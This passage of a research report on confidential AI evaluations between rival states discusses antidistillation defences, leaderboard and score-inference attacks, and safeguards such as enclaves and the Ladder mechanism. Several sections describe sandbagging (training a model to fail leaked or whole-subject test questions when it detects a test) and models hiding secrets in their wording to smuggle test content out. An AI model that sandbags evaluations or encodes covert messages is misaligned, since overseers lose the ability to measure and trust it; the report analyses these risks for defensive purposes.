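| Antidistillation sampling, strong | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |
| Adapter, strong | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79 |

The adapter clearly produces more readable text than antidistillation sampling. But the weak setting, which did not lower the teacher's score, lowered the student's by little more than one point, and that difference could be chance. Removing the whole benefit of distillation lowered the teacher's score by about 21 points. The effect also depends on the student. A Qwen student of similar size scored 78.6% on traces from the weak adapter and still scored 67.7% on traces from the strong one.

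### How long the protection lasts

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, June 2026) argues that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies how many different questions the distiller has, how many queries it can make and what the interface allows. Earlier tests had assumed a distiller that asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets.

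A repeat of the original GSM8K experiment used the same models, at settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. Under the old assumptions, antidistillation sampling reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Simple cleaning of the collected text, without further queries, brought the student back above its original score at every setting. With twice as many queries as questions, the protection almost disappeared at the three weakest settings. If the interface also let the user write the beginning of the model's answer, a distiller with enough queries could undo nearly all of the protection at every setting.

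The parties to a confidential evaluation control some of these conditions. They approve the code, so they can prevent the evaluator from writing the beginning of an answer. They also set the number of queries, but the earlier example allows ten samples per item, and two were nearly enough to defeat the weaker settings. After the release, nobody can stop the evaluator from using its answer key to pick out the correct attempts or from cleaning the text.

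The newer methods have held up better in the few tests that exist. When Ma and colleagues paraphrased the rewritten traces before training, the student performed even worse. Hartman and colleagues found that asking each question several times and keeping the longest answer did not defeat TARS. The adapter was less robust, since discarding the 20% of traces that were hardest for the student to predict raised the student's score at the strong setting from 34.2% to 44.6% in a single run, slightly above its score before distillation.

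None of these tests included the reinforcement learning that Javaheri and colleagues expect a real distiller to add. They tested antidistillation sampling on a small teacher at three strengths, which lowered its accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to the original. The resulting students were at first worse than a student trained on unaltered traces, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two weaker settings had almost caught up. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, mainly because the teacher had become too poor to teach anything. Javaheri and colleagues think that even the 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

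This experiment provides limited evidence because distillation had little lasting benefit for this student. Reinforcement learning alone raised its average score from 24.3% to 40.3%, and distilling first raised the final score only to 41.6%. The altered traces could therefore have removed at most about one point of that benefit. The finding would be more convincing if it held for a student like the larger Llama model, for which distillation added about six points.

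It may also apply less to dangerous skills. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and no program can check whether a laboratory procedure would work. But it is also difficult to protect a laboratory procedure by altering it. The experiments described here mostly used questions with a short final answer, which the owner can preserve while changing the reasoning, but in a laboratory procedure the steps are the answer. Javaheri and colleagues make the same point about mathematical proofs, where leaving out steps harms an honest researcher as much as a distiller.

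### What the evaluator loses

Altering outputs may stop the evaluator from judging how the model reasons, even if the score stays the same. Dao and colleagues call outputs that combine a correct answer with incoherent reasoning "anti-distillation hacking". They examined 100 GSM8K traces without knowing which method had produced each one. The reasoning was wrong, incomplete or inconsistent with the answer in 9 of the 40 correct answers from antidistillation sampling and 6 of the 42 from the adapter. The audit did not include unaltered traces, so it is unclear how many of these faults the alterations caused.

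TARS could do more harm to an evaluation than these figures indicate, because it first removes sentences containing doubts, plans and self-checks. An evaluator would probably look in those sentences for signs that the model suspected a test or planned to fail it. If the sentences are missing, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model never wrote them or TARS deleted them. Rewriting causes a similar problem, since the words are no longer the model's own.

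Alterations that change the score also make it hard to interpret. A model whose score drops from 89% to 80% because of an adapter looks the same from outside as a sandbagging model or a weaker one. If an agreement restricts models that score above a certain level, the owner has a reason to choose a strong alteration and attribute the low score to protection against distillation.

The owner can also aim the alteration at one subject. Savani and colleagues note that the error ℓ can measure any skill the owner wants to keep students from learning. If the owner calculates ℓ from questions about engineering viruses, the method will favour tokens that teach virology badly, and the model's own virology answers may degrade most. An evaluator testing for virology skill could then conclude that the model lacks it.

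Rewriting can also lead an evaluator to overestimate the teacher. It raised the teacher's score by about 22% on MATH and by as much as 34.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU, but these scores measure the teacher and the rewriter together.

Evaluators who test models through an ordinary API face these problems without having agreed to them. Honest evaluations can look like distillation, so a company that follows the US agencies' advice might alter its answers to an evaluator without saying so. Some companies already change what their models receive or return. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the company's API silently added made-up tool definitions to the instructions in some sessions. An evaluator who did not know about such additions could not describe the conditions under which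 they tested the model.

### Conditions for valid use

The most important safeguard is to grade the unaltered output inside the enclave and alter only the text that leaves it. This is easy with rewriting and TARS, which start from a finished answer, so the score and the released text come from the same attempt. Antidistillation sampling and the adapter change the answer as the model writes it, so the enclave has to run the model twice. For the graded run, setting λ or the adapter's strength to zero restores ordinary sampling from the original teacher.

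If the evaluator wants to study the reasoning, the enclave has to analyse the unaltered traces too. For example, the enclave could use a classifier to count the traces that mention being tested, and release only the count. The evaluator should draw its conclusions from such counts and use the altered traces only as illustrations.

The owner also has to declare the alteration in advance, including the method, its strength and the outputs it affects. Attestation can then confirm that the enclave ran the agreed program and graded the answers before altering them. It cannot reveal an undeclared adapter that the owner included in the model's secret weights, because a hash identifies a file without showing what the file does. The evaluator would need separate evidence that the tested weights are the ones the owner actually uses.

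The declaration should include the measured loss of accuracy as well as the value of λ, because the same λ can have very different effects. Three experiments used the same teacher and proxy. In Savani and colleagues' experiment, a λ of about 0.004 reduced the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 71%. Libon and colleagues could raise λ to 0.107 before accuracy fell that far, while Hartman and colleagues measured only 39% at 0.08. Other details of the three implementations presumably differed.

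The parties can check that figure by running the model on public questions with and without the alteration. They can use many questions, because public questions contain none of the evaluator's secrets and total scores reveal very little about the weights. They will need many to distinguish the alteration's effect from chance. If an alteration lowers a score from 89% to 80%, the difference on 50 questions is only about 1.3 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. On 1,000 questions, it is more than five times the standard error.

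The public questions should resemble the private test, since an alteration lowers scores more in some subjects than in others. In Dao and colleagues' original runs, switching from the weak to the strong adapter lowered the teacher's score by 25 points on GSM8K, 16 on MATH and 9 on MMLU. An owner could also write code that recognises public questions and alters those answers less. To guard against this, the enclave can report scores with and without the alteration on the private test as well. For 50 items, this doubles the maximum release to 11.3 bits.

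An evaluation that meets these conditions may not need altered text much. Releasing only 50 answers, as suggested earlier, already gives a distiller little to train on. Alteration would matter more when an evaluator wants thousands of full traces, but that evaluator usually wants to read the reasoning as the model wrote it.

A watermark interferes less with the evaluation. Ma and colleagues also used their rewriting model to hide a secret association in 10% of the traces, instructing it to leave the logical steps and the answer unchanged. A student trained on the traces learns the association and outputs it when given the right prompt. With 20 queries per check, this method identified such students in at least 99% of trials, with false alarms in at most 2%. The watermark gives the owner evidence to use against an evaluator who has broken a contract, but it does not prevent distillation. The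 owner must also be able to query the suspected model, which a rival state is unlikely to allow if it has trained that model in secret.

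## What a state learns from a rival's dangerous-capability tests

Output budgets for answers, altered text and watermarks protect the model owner. The evaluator's secret is the test itself, which is most sensitive when the two parties are rival states and the questions measure dangerous capabilities, meaning a model's ability to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks. A company that obtains such a test mainly learns how to score better. A state also learns something about its rival's defences, because the rival's weapons and security experts helped write the questions.

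### What the questions reveal

Suppose State A tests State B's model with 200 questions about cyberattacks, and State B obtains the whole test, including the code that runs and grades it.

| Part of the test | What State B can infer | When the information goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions on each topic | Which threats A takes seriously | When A's priorities change |
| Answer key and grading rules | What A's experts know | When they learn more |
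| Pass mark | How much ability A will tolerate | When A moves the mark |
| Prompts, tools and number of attempts | How well A can draw out a model's abilities | When A improves its methods |
| Missing topics | What A has overlooked or avoids mentioning | When A adds them |
| Exact wording | Which questions to prepare for | When A replaces them |

The number of questions on a subject is fairly weak evidence of how much it worries A. If 60 questions concern electricity grids and two concern banks, A may be worried about its grid, or its staff may have found grid questions easier to write and grade.

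The answer key is usually more sensitive. If it gives credit for a detail that appears in no public source, B learns both that the detail is correct and that A knows it. A question that assumes an unpublished fact can reveal this even without its answer. Mistakes in the key are also useful to B, since they show what A's experts have misunderstood.

Prompts and tools matter because models often show their full ability only with suitable instructions, software and repeated attempts. Drawing out that ability is called elicitation. Anthropic says it gave American and British government testers versions of its models without safeguards, details of how the safeguards work, a list of known vulnerabilities and direct access to classifier scores. A rival state would be unlikely to give A's testers this much help, so their tests would probably underestimate what B's model can do. B could work out roughly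 how large the underestimate was from the test code.

B can identify missing topics only if it has the whole test, because a few leaked questions show some of what A tests for but not what it leaves out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to list every worrying capability in advance, so any test is likely to have gaps. But A may also have left out a topic deliberately because asking about it would give away a secret.

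### Training to the test

B can also use leaked questions more directly, to manipulate its own model's test results. If an agreement restricts high-scoring models, B can train its model to get the leaked questions wrong while keeping the ability they measure, which is a form of sandbagging. If the test instead checks that the model refuses harmful requests, B can train it to refuse the particular requests that leaked.

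Even if B knows only the topic and not the exact questions, it can train the model to do badly on the whole subject when the model detects a test. Petrie and colleagues call making evaluations robust against such training a very difficult open problem. They think special hardware could plausibly verify that no such training had taken place, but that keeping the training private at the same time would be hard.

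Training on exact questions is easier to catch. A can mix 50 old questions with 50 new ones of equal difficulty. If the model answers 30% of the old questions correctly and 60% of the new ones, the difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference of 10 percentage points would be only about one standard error. If B has suppressed the whole subject, both scores fall and A can't detect it this way.

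Replacing leaked questions resets the test's output budget as far as training is concerned, but B keeps what it has learned about A's fears, knowledge and methods. A budget meant to protect that information must carry over to every later test by the same experts.

### How governments protect their tests

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believes this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. Because the government tested the model in its own environment, it did not have to send its questions to Anthropic.

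After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read. The company used the list to build a classifier and had begun running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic by August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

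To check the classifier, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, and the NNSA confirmed that the results matched the correct labels. With artificial prompts, Anthropic could test the classifier without seeing the NNSA's classified information or showing the NNSA its customers' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. But the artificial prompts did not fully represent what people actually write, and on real traffic the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

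For cyberattacks, the US government keeps even the standard secret. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The process also sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a decision made by the director of the National Security Agency. Developers may volunteer such models for government examination for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

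The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August without disclosing the document, the measures it uses or when testing would start. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that an official who discussed the programme that month did not name the participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to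 Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to produce the key ones.

This secrecy makes it harder for a developer to aim just below the threshold, but it also makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to check the result. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, act as independent assessors. Rival states, however, would struggle to agree on an assessor. A state whose model fails a secret test also has good reason to dispute the result and demand to see the questions, so even a verdict that doesn't reveal the test may create pressure to disclose it later.

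### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms control has long faced a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections under an agreement must reveal enough for one state to be confident that the other is complying, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a large military advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

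In their model, one state can secretly build weapons and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that the cheater would lose if caught, G is its gain if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The chance of discovery on the left includes λ because, in the model, everyone can see a weapon once it exists.

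With invented values of λ = 10%, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts. If the weapon is twice as valuable (G = 200), monitoring has to catch 89%. Monitoring also has an upper limit, because more revealing inspections give the monitoring state more to exploit. If that state would rather attack or arm than keep the deal once τ passes 50%, an agreement is possible when G = 100 but not when G = 200. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing except compliance.

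Iraq obstructed some weapons inspections even after it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up these weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. The same office protected Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. A state that refuses a model evaluation may likewise be protecting something other than a dangerous model.

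Britain opposed inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material had become. An evaluator may have the same reason to hide a test if the test would reveal how little its experts know or how many threats it cannot yet measure.

Narrower inspections can also ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting almost any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with a narrower scheme. At one production facility, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. A nuclear information barrier similarly shows inspectors only an agreed result.

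Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in those races, whether or not the trade-off caused it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that safe ways to share information matter only once rivals are open to a deal.

### How the argument applies to AI

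Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the restricted capability is small, quick to produce or similar to a civilian product, because inspectors then have to look more closely. They therefore expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. An AI model is a file that someone can copy quickly, and the same model may both write business software and find ways to break into it.

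Inspections of AI developers could be very intrusive. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. They acknowledge that states may object on grounds of privacy and sovereignty. Petrie and colleagues warn that verification by current methods could compromise national security and speed up the transfer of technology between rivals. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a treaty that requires tests of how much a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. They say any verification scheme must preserve confidentiality, especially that of models, data and code.

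Coe and Vaynman, like Petrie and colleagues, see a possible solution in a trusted third party that would inspect everything and report only whether a state was complying. Since the major powers are unlikely to agree on such an organisation, Petrie and colleagues propose that tamper-proof hardware attached to AI chips do the inspecting and reporting, including evaluations that protect both sides' secrets. An enclave in a confidential evaluation has the same purpose.

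Arms inspections mostly reveal information about the inspected state, but a dangerous-capability test can also reveal what the evaluating state knows, because its questions contain some of that knowledge. A more thorough test measures the rival's model better but puts more of the evaluator's knowledge at risk. The risk remains even if the tested state receives only scores, because scores can reveal some of the test's content.

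### Public benchmarks and outdated questions

A leak does less damage if the rival already had the information. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The company Scale developed it with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. Every other government can already learn from the benchmark's publication that the United States considers this risk worth measuring.

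Test questions also become less useful over time. Once leading models answer nearly all of them correctly, the evaluator has to write harder ones, and a rival gains nothing by training on the old set.

These points apply well to ordinary questions and general topics but are less convincing for expert knowledge, since a fact about a weapon may remain secret for decades after the question that contained it has become too easy. Governments also choose what to publish, so the questions they hold back are likely to be more sensitive. A rival that obtained those questions could compare them with the public benchmarks and see what the government wanted to hide.

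State A could test a rival's model using only questions based on public knowledge, and reserve classified questions for testing models from its own companies. A leak would then reveal little about what A's experts know. But the test could not show whether the rival's model had worked out or acquired the unpublished information that A worries about most.

### Scores as intelligence about the tested state

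A score gives the evaluator intelligence about the tested state. If State A tests State B's model and it does well at finding software flaws, A learns how much help B's hackers may have. Separate scores for each subject show where B is strong, and scores for successive versions show how fast B is improving.

American policy has become more secretive about such results. In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the body had stopped publishing its research by November. Public evidence does not establish that the reason was fear of informing rivals. The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering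 model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A spy could then steal results from the evaluator without attacking the enclave.

Low scores can be sensitive too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that armed forces may want to prove that a system is too weak to threaten anyone, but the proof also exposes a military weakness, just as inspections of Britain's stocks would have. A state that wants to deter its rivals might therefore train its model to do well on leaked questions so that it appears more capable than it is.

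## Inferring test content from scores

A model owner that receives only total scores can still learn about the test by submitting several models and comparing their totals. It can work out the correct answers to a yes-or-no test, or estimate how many items cover each subject on a test with written answers.

### Solving for the answers

Machine-learning competitions show contestants the questions, keep the correct answers secret and report a score for each set of answers. Suppose a test has four yes-or-no questions, and the correct answers are yes, no, no, yes. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject can work them out from the scores of four submissions.

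| Submitted answers | Score | What the contestant learns |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no, no | 2 | Two of the correct answers are "no" |
| yes, no, no, no | 3 | Item 1 is "yes" |
| no, yes, no, no | 1 | Item 2 is "no" |
| no, no, yes, no | 1 | Item 3 is "no" |

Items 2 and 3 account for both "no" answers, so item 4 must be "yes". The same method solves n items with n submissions, because each exact total gives one equation about n unknown answers. Changing several answers at once can reduce the number of submissions. But eight submissions are too few to guarantee solving 50 items, because the answers contain 50 bits of information and eight totals carry at most 45.4 bits.

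Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, solved a live competition in a similar way. Contestants had to give the probability that each of 512 medical images belonged to each of three classes. The score was the average log-loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct class falls. With two images, for example, a contestant can choose probabilities so that the penalty for the first image is 2, 1 or 0.7, depending on its correct class, and the penalty for the second is 8, 4 or 0.02. Only penalties of 2 and 4 average to 3, so a score of 3 reveals both classes.

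Whitehill eventually inferred the labels of six images per submission, and of all 512 in fewer than 100 submissions. He reached fourth place out of 848 without training a model. The organisers based the final ranking on a larger set of images, and his entry fell to 225th.

### Voting on random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that does not need exact scores:

1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no answers.
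2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Random lists of answers get about half the items right, but some do slightly better by luck. Each list kept for scoring above half is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given item. A majority vote across the kept lists adds up these small advantages, while many of the errors cancel out. After k submissions on a test of n items, the final list's accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(k/n). On a 50-item test, its expected score is about 36 after 50 submissions and 44 after 200.

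The attacker still knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the reported score. The reported score improved steadily, but accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at about 50%.

Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack, because the attacker only needs to know whether each list scored above half. On a 50-item test, a pass or fail result with a pass mark of 26 would be enough. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, count the possible sequences of scores, as one does for an output budget, and find that no strategy can gain more than about √(k log(n+1)/n), so the simple vote is close to the best possible attack.

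Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, points out that the attack also works with random rules instead of random lists, so a model owner could use it without seeing the questions. For example, the owner's code could turn the text of each question into a number and answer "yes" if the number is even. Different rules would give different sets of answers, and the final version would take a vote among the rules that scored well. The owner would get an inflated score without learning the content of any question.

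### Comparing two versions of a model

Random answers are useless on most tests of dangerous capabilities, because a random string of words is almost never a correct laboratory procedure. The owner can learn more by submitting two versions of its model, one with virology knowledge removed. If the complete version scores 40 out of 50 and the reduced version scores 28, about 12 items probably depend on virology. Both versions answer as well as they can, so their behaviour would not reveal the comparison, whereas a model built to leak the questions could be detected by its behaviour.

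The owner can repeat this for other subjects, as in the following invented example.

| Version | Total score | Items that seem to need the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40 | |
| Without virology | 28 | 12 |
| Without chemistry | 33 | 7 |
| Without hacking | 22 | 18 |
| Without nuclear physics | 37 | 3 |

These five totals carry at most 28 bits of information, but they give a rival state a rough idea of which threats the evaluator takes seriously. The owner could then divide virology into narrower subjects and repeat the procedure.

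In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) warn that contestants in visual puzzle competitions could learn about the hidden puzzles by observing how their scores changed when they modified their programs. The organisers used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions between 2020 and 2024 and disclosed about 10,000 scores. Chollet and colleagues consider the risk substantial but do not measure how much anyone learned. In principle, 10,000 scores on 100 puzzles can carry about 66,600 bits of information.

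### How reliable the comparison is

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. On a 50-item test, the total score has a standard deviation of 2.8 items for a model with an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, and 3.5 items for a model with a 56% chance. The difference between the two totals has a standard error of 4.5 items, so an observed drop of 12 items is consistent with a true drop of about 3 to 21.

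This is the worst case, because both versions answer the same 50 items, and a model usually gets some items right every time and others wrong every time. If only ten items in each run were uncertain, each with a 50% chance of being answered correctly, the standard error would be 2.2 and the range would narrow to about 8 to 16. The drop of 3 for nuclear physics could still be due to chance.

An evaluator who samples each item ten times to get a more reliable score also makes the owner's comparison more reliable. Even in the worst case, reporting the average reduces the standard error from 4.5 to 1.4 and narrows the range to about 9 to 15.

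Repetition does not remove systematic errors. If the complete model answers only 80% of virology items correctly, losing 12 correct answers suggests that the test has about 15 virology items. Removing virology may also damage the model's knowledge of bacteria or immunology, which would make the estimate too high. The owner can correct for this by testing both versions on public questions and measuring how much accuracy drops in each subject.

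Subscores make the comparison much easier. Five subscores on ten items each have 161,051 possible combinations, or 17.3 bits, compared with 5.7 bits for the total score. The headings and the number of items under each may reveal the mix of subjects without any comparison. Random variation in the hacking items no longer obscures a drop in the virology score. A contestant who knows which items belong to which heading can also solve a yes-or-no test faster by changing one answer under each of the five headings at once, which takes ten submissions for 50 items instead of 50.

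An evaluator who sees the results for each item may notice that a version of the model fails only on virology and decide to withhold its total score. But if the evaluator withholds totals only in such cases, the model's owner can infer that the test includes virology.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt propose a way of reporting scores that reduces what contestants can learn from repeated submissions. Before the first submission, the organiser chooses a margin. The Ladder mechanism then works as follows:

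1. Score the new submission in secret.
2. If it is the first submission, or if it beats the last released score by more than the margin, round its score to a multiple of the margin and release it.
3. Otherwise, release the previous score again.

With a margin of five items, five submissions might produce these results:

| Actual score | Released score |
|---|---|
| 30 | 30 |
| 33 | 30 |
| 36 | 35 |
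| 28 | 35 |
| 41 | 40 |

The Ladder hides how far a submission falls below the best score so far. If the owner submits the complete model first and then the version without virology, it sees 40 both times. If it submits the reduced version first, that version's score of 28 appears as 30 and the complete version's appears as 40, so the owner estimates that about ten items depend on virology. The owner can also start with a version that lacks several subjects and restore them one at a time, although it would miss any subject that adds five items or fewer.

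The Ladder limits how often this can happen. Released scores never fall, and in this example they can take only 11 values, so fifty submissions reveal at most 36 bits, compared with 284 if the owner sees every total. This limit applies to each owner only if the evaluator keeps one record for all of that owner's models.

Honest developers seem to lose little from such restrictions. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition and found only small changes among the top ten. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter version that reveals only whether a submission improved on the best so far. AI agents used this feedback to develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. On unseen data, their models did at least as well as those of agents given full scores. If testing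 stops after 50 submissions or the seventh improvement, whichever comes first, this version reveals at most 24 bits.

### What the Ladder guarantees on 50 items

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep scores accurate. They want the released score to stay close to the best model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions. After k submissions on n items, the error is, with high probability, at most of order:

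(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This grows very slowly with the number of submissions, whereas ordinary reporting can produce errors that grow in proportion to √k. But for 50 submissions on 50 items, the expression is 0.54, or 54 percentage points, even before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The full theorem avoids this constant:

chance of an error above ε + η ≤ exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4k/η) + 1 )

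Here η is the margin and ε is the additional error allowed, both as fractions of the full score. With the best choice of margin for this test, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the released score is within 91 percentage points of the true accuracy. To guarantee an error of at most 10 points, the test would need about 32,000 items.

A small test is inaccurate even without repeated submissions, since a single score on 50 fresh items has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The 36-bit limit follows from counting the possible releases, so the weak guarantee does not affect it.

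### Hardt's attack and repair

The vote on random answers soon fails against the Ladder, because each improvement makes another random list less likely to beat the best score so far by the required margin. Hardt found a way around this for an attacker who already knows some of the answers. The attacker gets those items wrong on purpose at first, then corrects a few each time the released score rises. The corrections bring the next list close to the threshold, so whether the score rises again depends on how well the random answers did.

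The attacker uses up known answers at every step, so with a margin of five items, 20 known answers allow only about four score increases. The attack therefore works better on a large test with a small margin.

Hardt's fix, called the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the released score. This reduces the error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Hardt also proves that no method can improve on n^(−1/3) if the scores it releases always stay close to the actual ones.

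This improvement does not help a 50-item test. With 50 submissions and the logarithmic factors included, both bounds are about 54 percentage points, ignoring their unspecified constants. In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the voting attack. On 50 items, that standard deviation would be 42 percentage points, or 21 items, making the score almost meaningless.

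### Repeated submission in practice

Companies submit many versions of a model when the rules allow it. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by asking visitors to compare two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions there and choose which result to publish. In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision tasks.

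To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the advantage of choosing the best of many versions, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

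Companies on Chatbot Arena can read the prompts that their models answer, so they don't need to infer them from scores. The 27 versions are therefore evidence of how many times a company will submit, but not evidence that it has reconstructed a hidden test. Still, 27 total scores on a secret 50-item test could carry up to 153 bits of information, and would let an owner compare its complete model with 26 versions that each lack a different subject.

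Repeated submission has often done less damage than the theory allows. Hardt and Recht describe how researchers made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that developers had used for years. All models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed mostly the same, which suggests that developers had not adapted much to the images in the old tests. Hardt and Recht think one reason is that developers only pay attention to clear improvements, which has much the same effect as the Ladder. However, these developers were trying to build better image classifiers, while a state that wants to learn about a rival's test would choose its submissions for that purpose.

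### Rules for reporting scores

A limit on submissions has to be very low to prevent comparisons between versions, because an owner can investigate one subject with two total scores and four subjects with five. The evaluator should therefore test only models that the owner intends to use or release, and report a single total score for each. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena allow each company at most three private versions at a time and permanently publish every result. In a confidential evaluation, the parties could keep a permanent private record of every result instead, and an owner that had submitted a model with no knowledge of virology would have to explain why.

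Using fresh items for each submission prevents the owner from solving for the answers or combining votes, but it does not hide the mix of subjects if every set has the same proportions. A test that always includes 15 virology items will show a similar drop for the reduced model, although the different items add some random variation. The evaluator can vary the proportions, but this makes total scores harder to compare.

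The puzzle competition now uses one set of 120 puzzles for scores during the competition and another 120 for the final ranking (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). An evaluator testing a rival state's model could similarly use questions based on public knowledge for early feedback and save the sensitive ones for one final test.

The evaluator should not give the owner subscores from either set. If the model fails and the owner needs to know which subject caused the failure, the evaluator can name the subject after the final test, but should then assume the owner knows the test covers it.

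## Models and test code built to smuggle secrets out

In the previous section, the owner drew conclusions from the total scores of submitted models that answered as well as they could. An owner could instead train a model to encode what it reads in its answers, for example by how it chooses between equally good ones. Anyone who knows the rule for choosing can then decode the information from the answers or the score.

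Reviewing the code does not reveal such a model, because the allow-list that Trask and colleagues describe does not restrict the weights. A signalling model can run on exactly the same code as an ordinary one.

The signal also has to reach the owner. A score reported to the owner always does, but a message hidden in full answers does so only if the evaluator publishes or quotes them.

### How much free text can carry

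In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) measured how well ordinary-looking text can carry a secret. They fine-tuned two open 8-billion-parameter models to take a 32-bit secret (four letters) from the prompt and hide it in the wording of their answers to everyday requests. A single answer from the better model revealed the whole secret 87% of the time. A majority vote over three answers raised this to over 97%.

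The 87% applies to requests that appeared in the model's training, combined with new secrets. On new requests, an answer revealed the whole secret only 52% to 60% of the time, although at least 92% of the bits were correct. The secret also came after a label such as "Key". When the researchers surrounded the secret with long, unrelated text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy also dropped for secrets longer than 32 bits.

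Test questions don't have such labels, so copying their exact wording would probably be harder. But an owner may only want to know which subjects the test covers, which a few unreliable bits could be enough to reveal.

The models hid about one bit per token. At that rate, fifty answers of 2,000 tokens could hold 100,000 bits, more than the 85,000 that a 50-item test can contain. The longest secret in the experiments was 64 bits, so nobody has shown that a model could send a whole test this way. Still, an evaluator that plans to publish full answers cannot assume they are too short to hold its questions.

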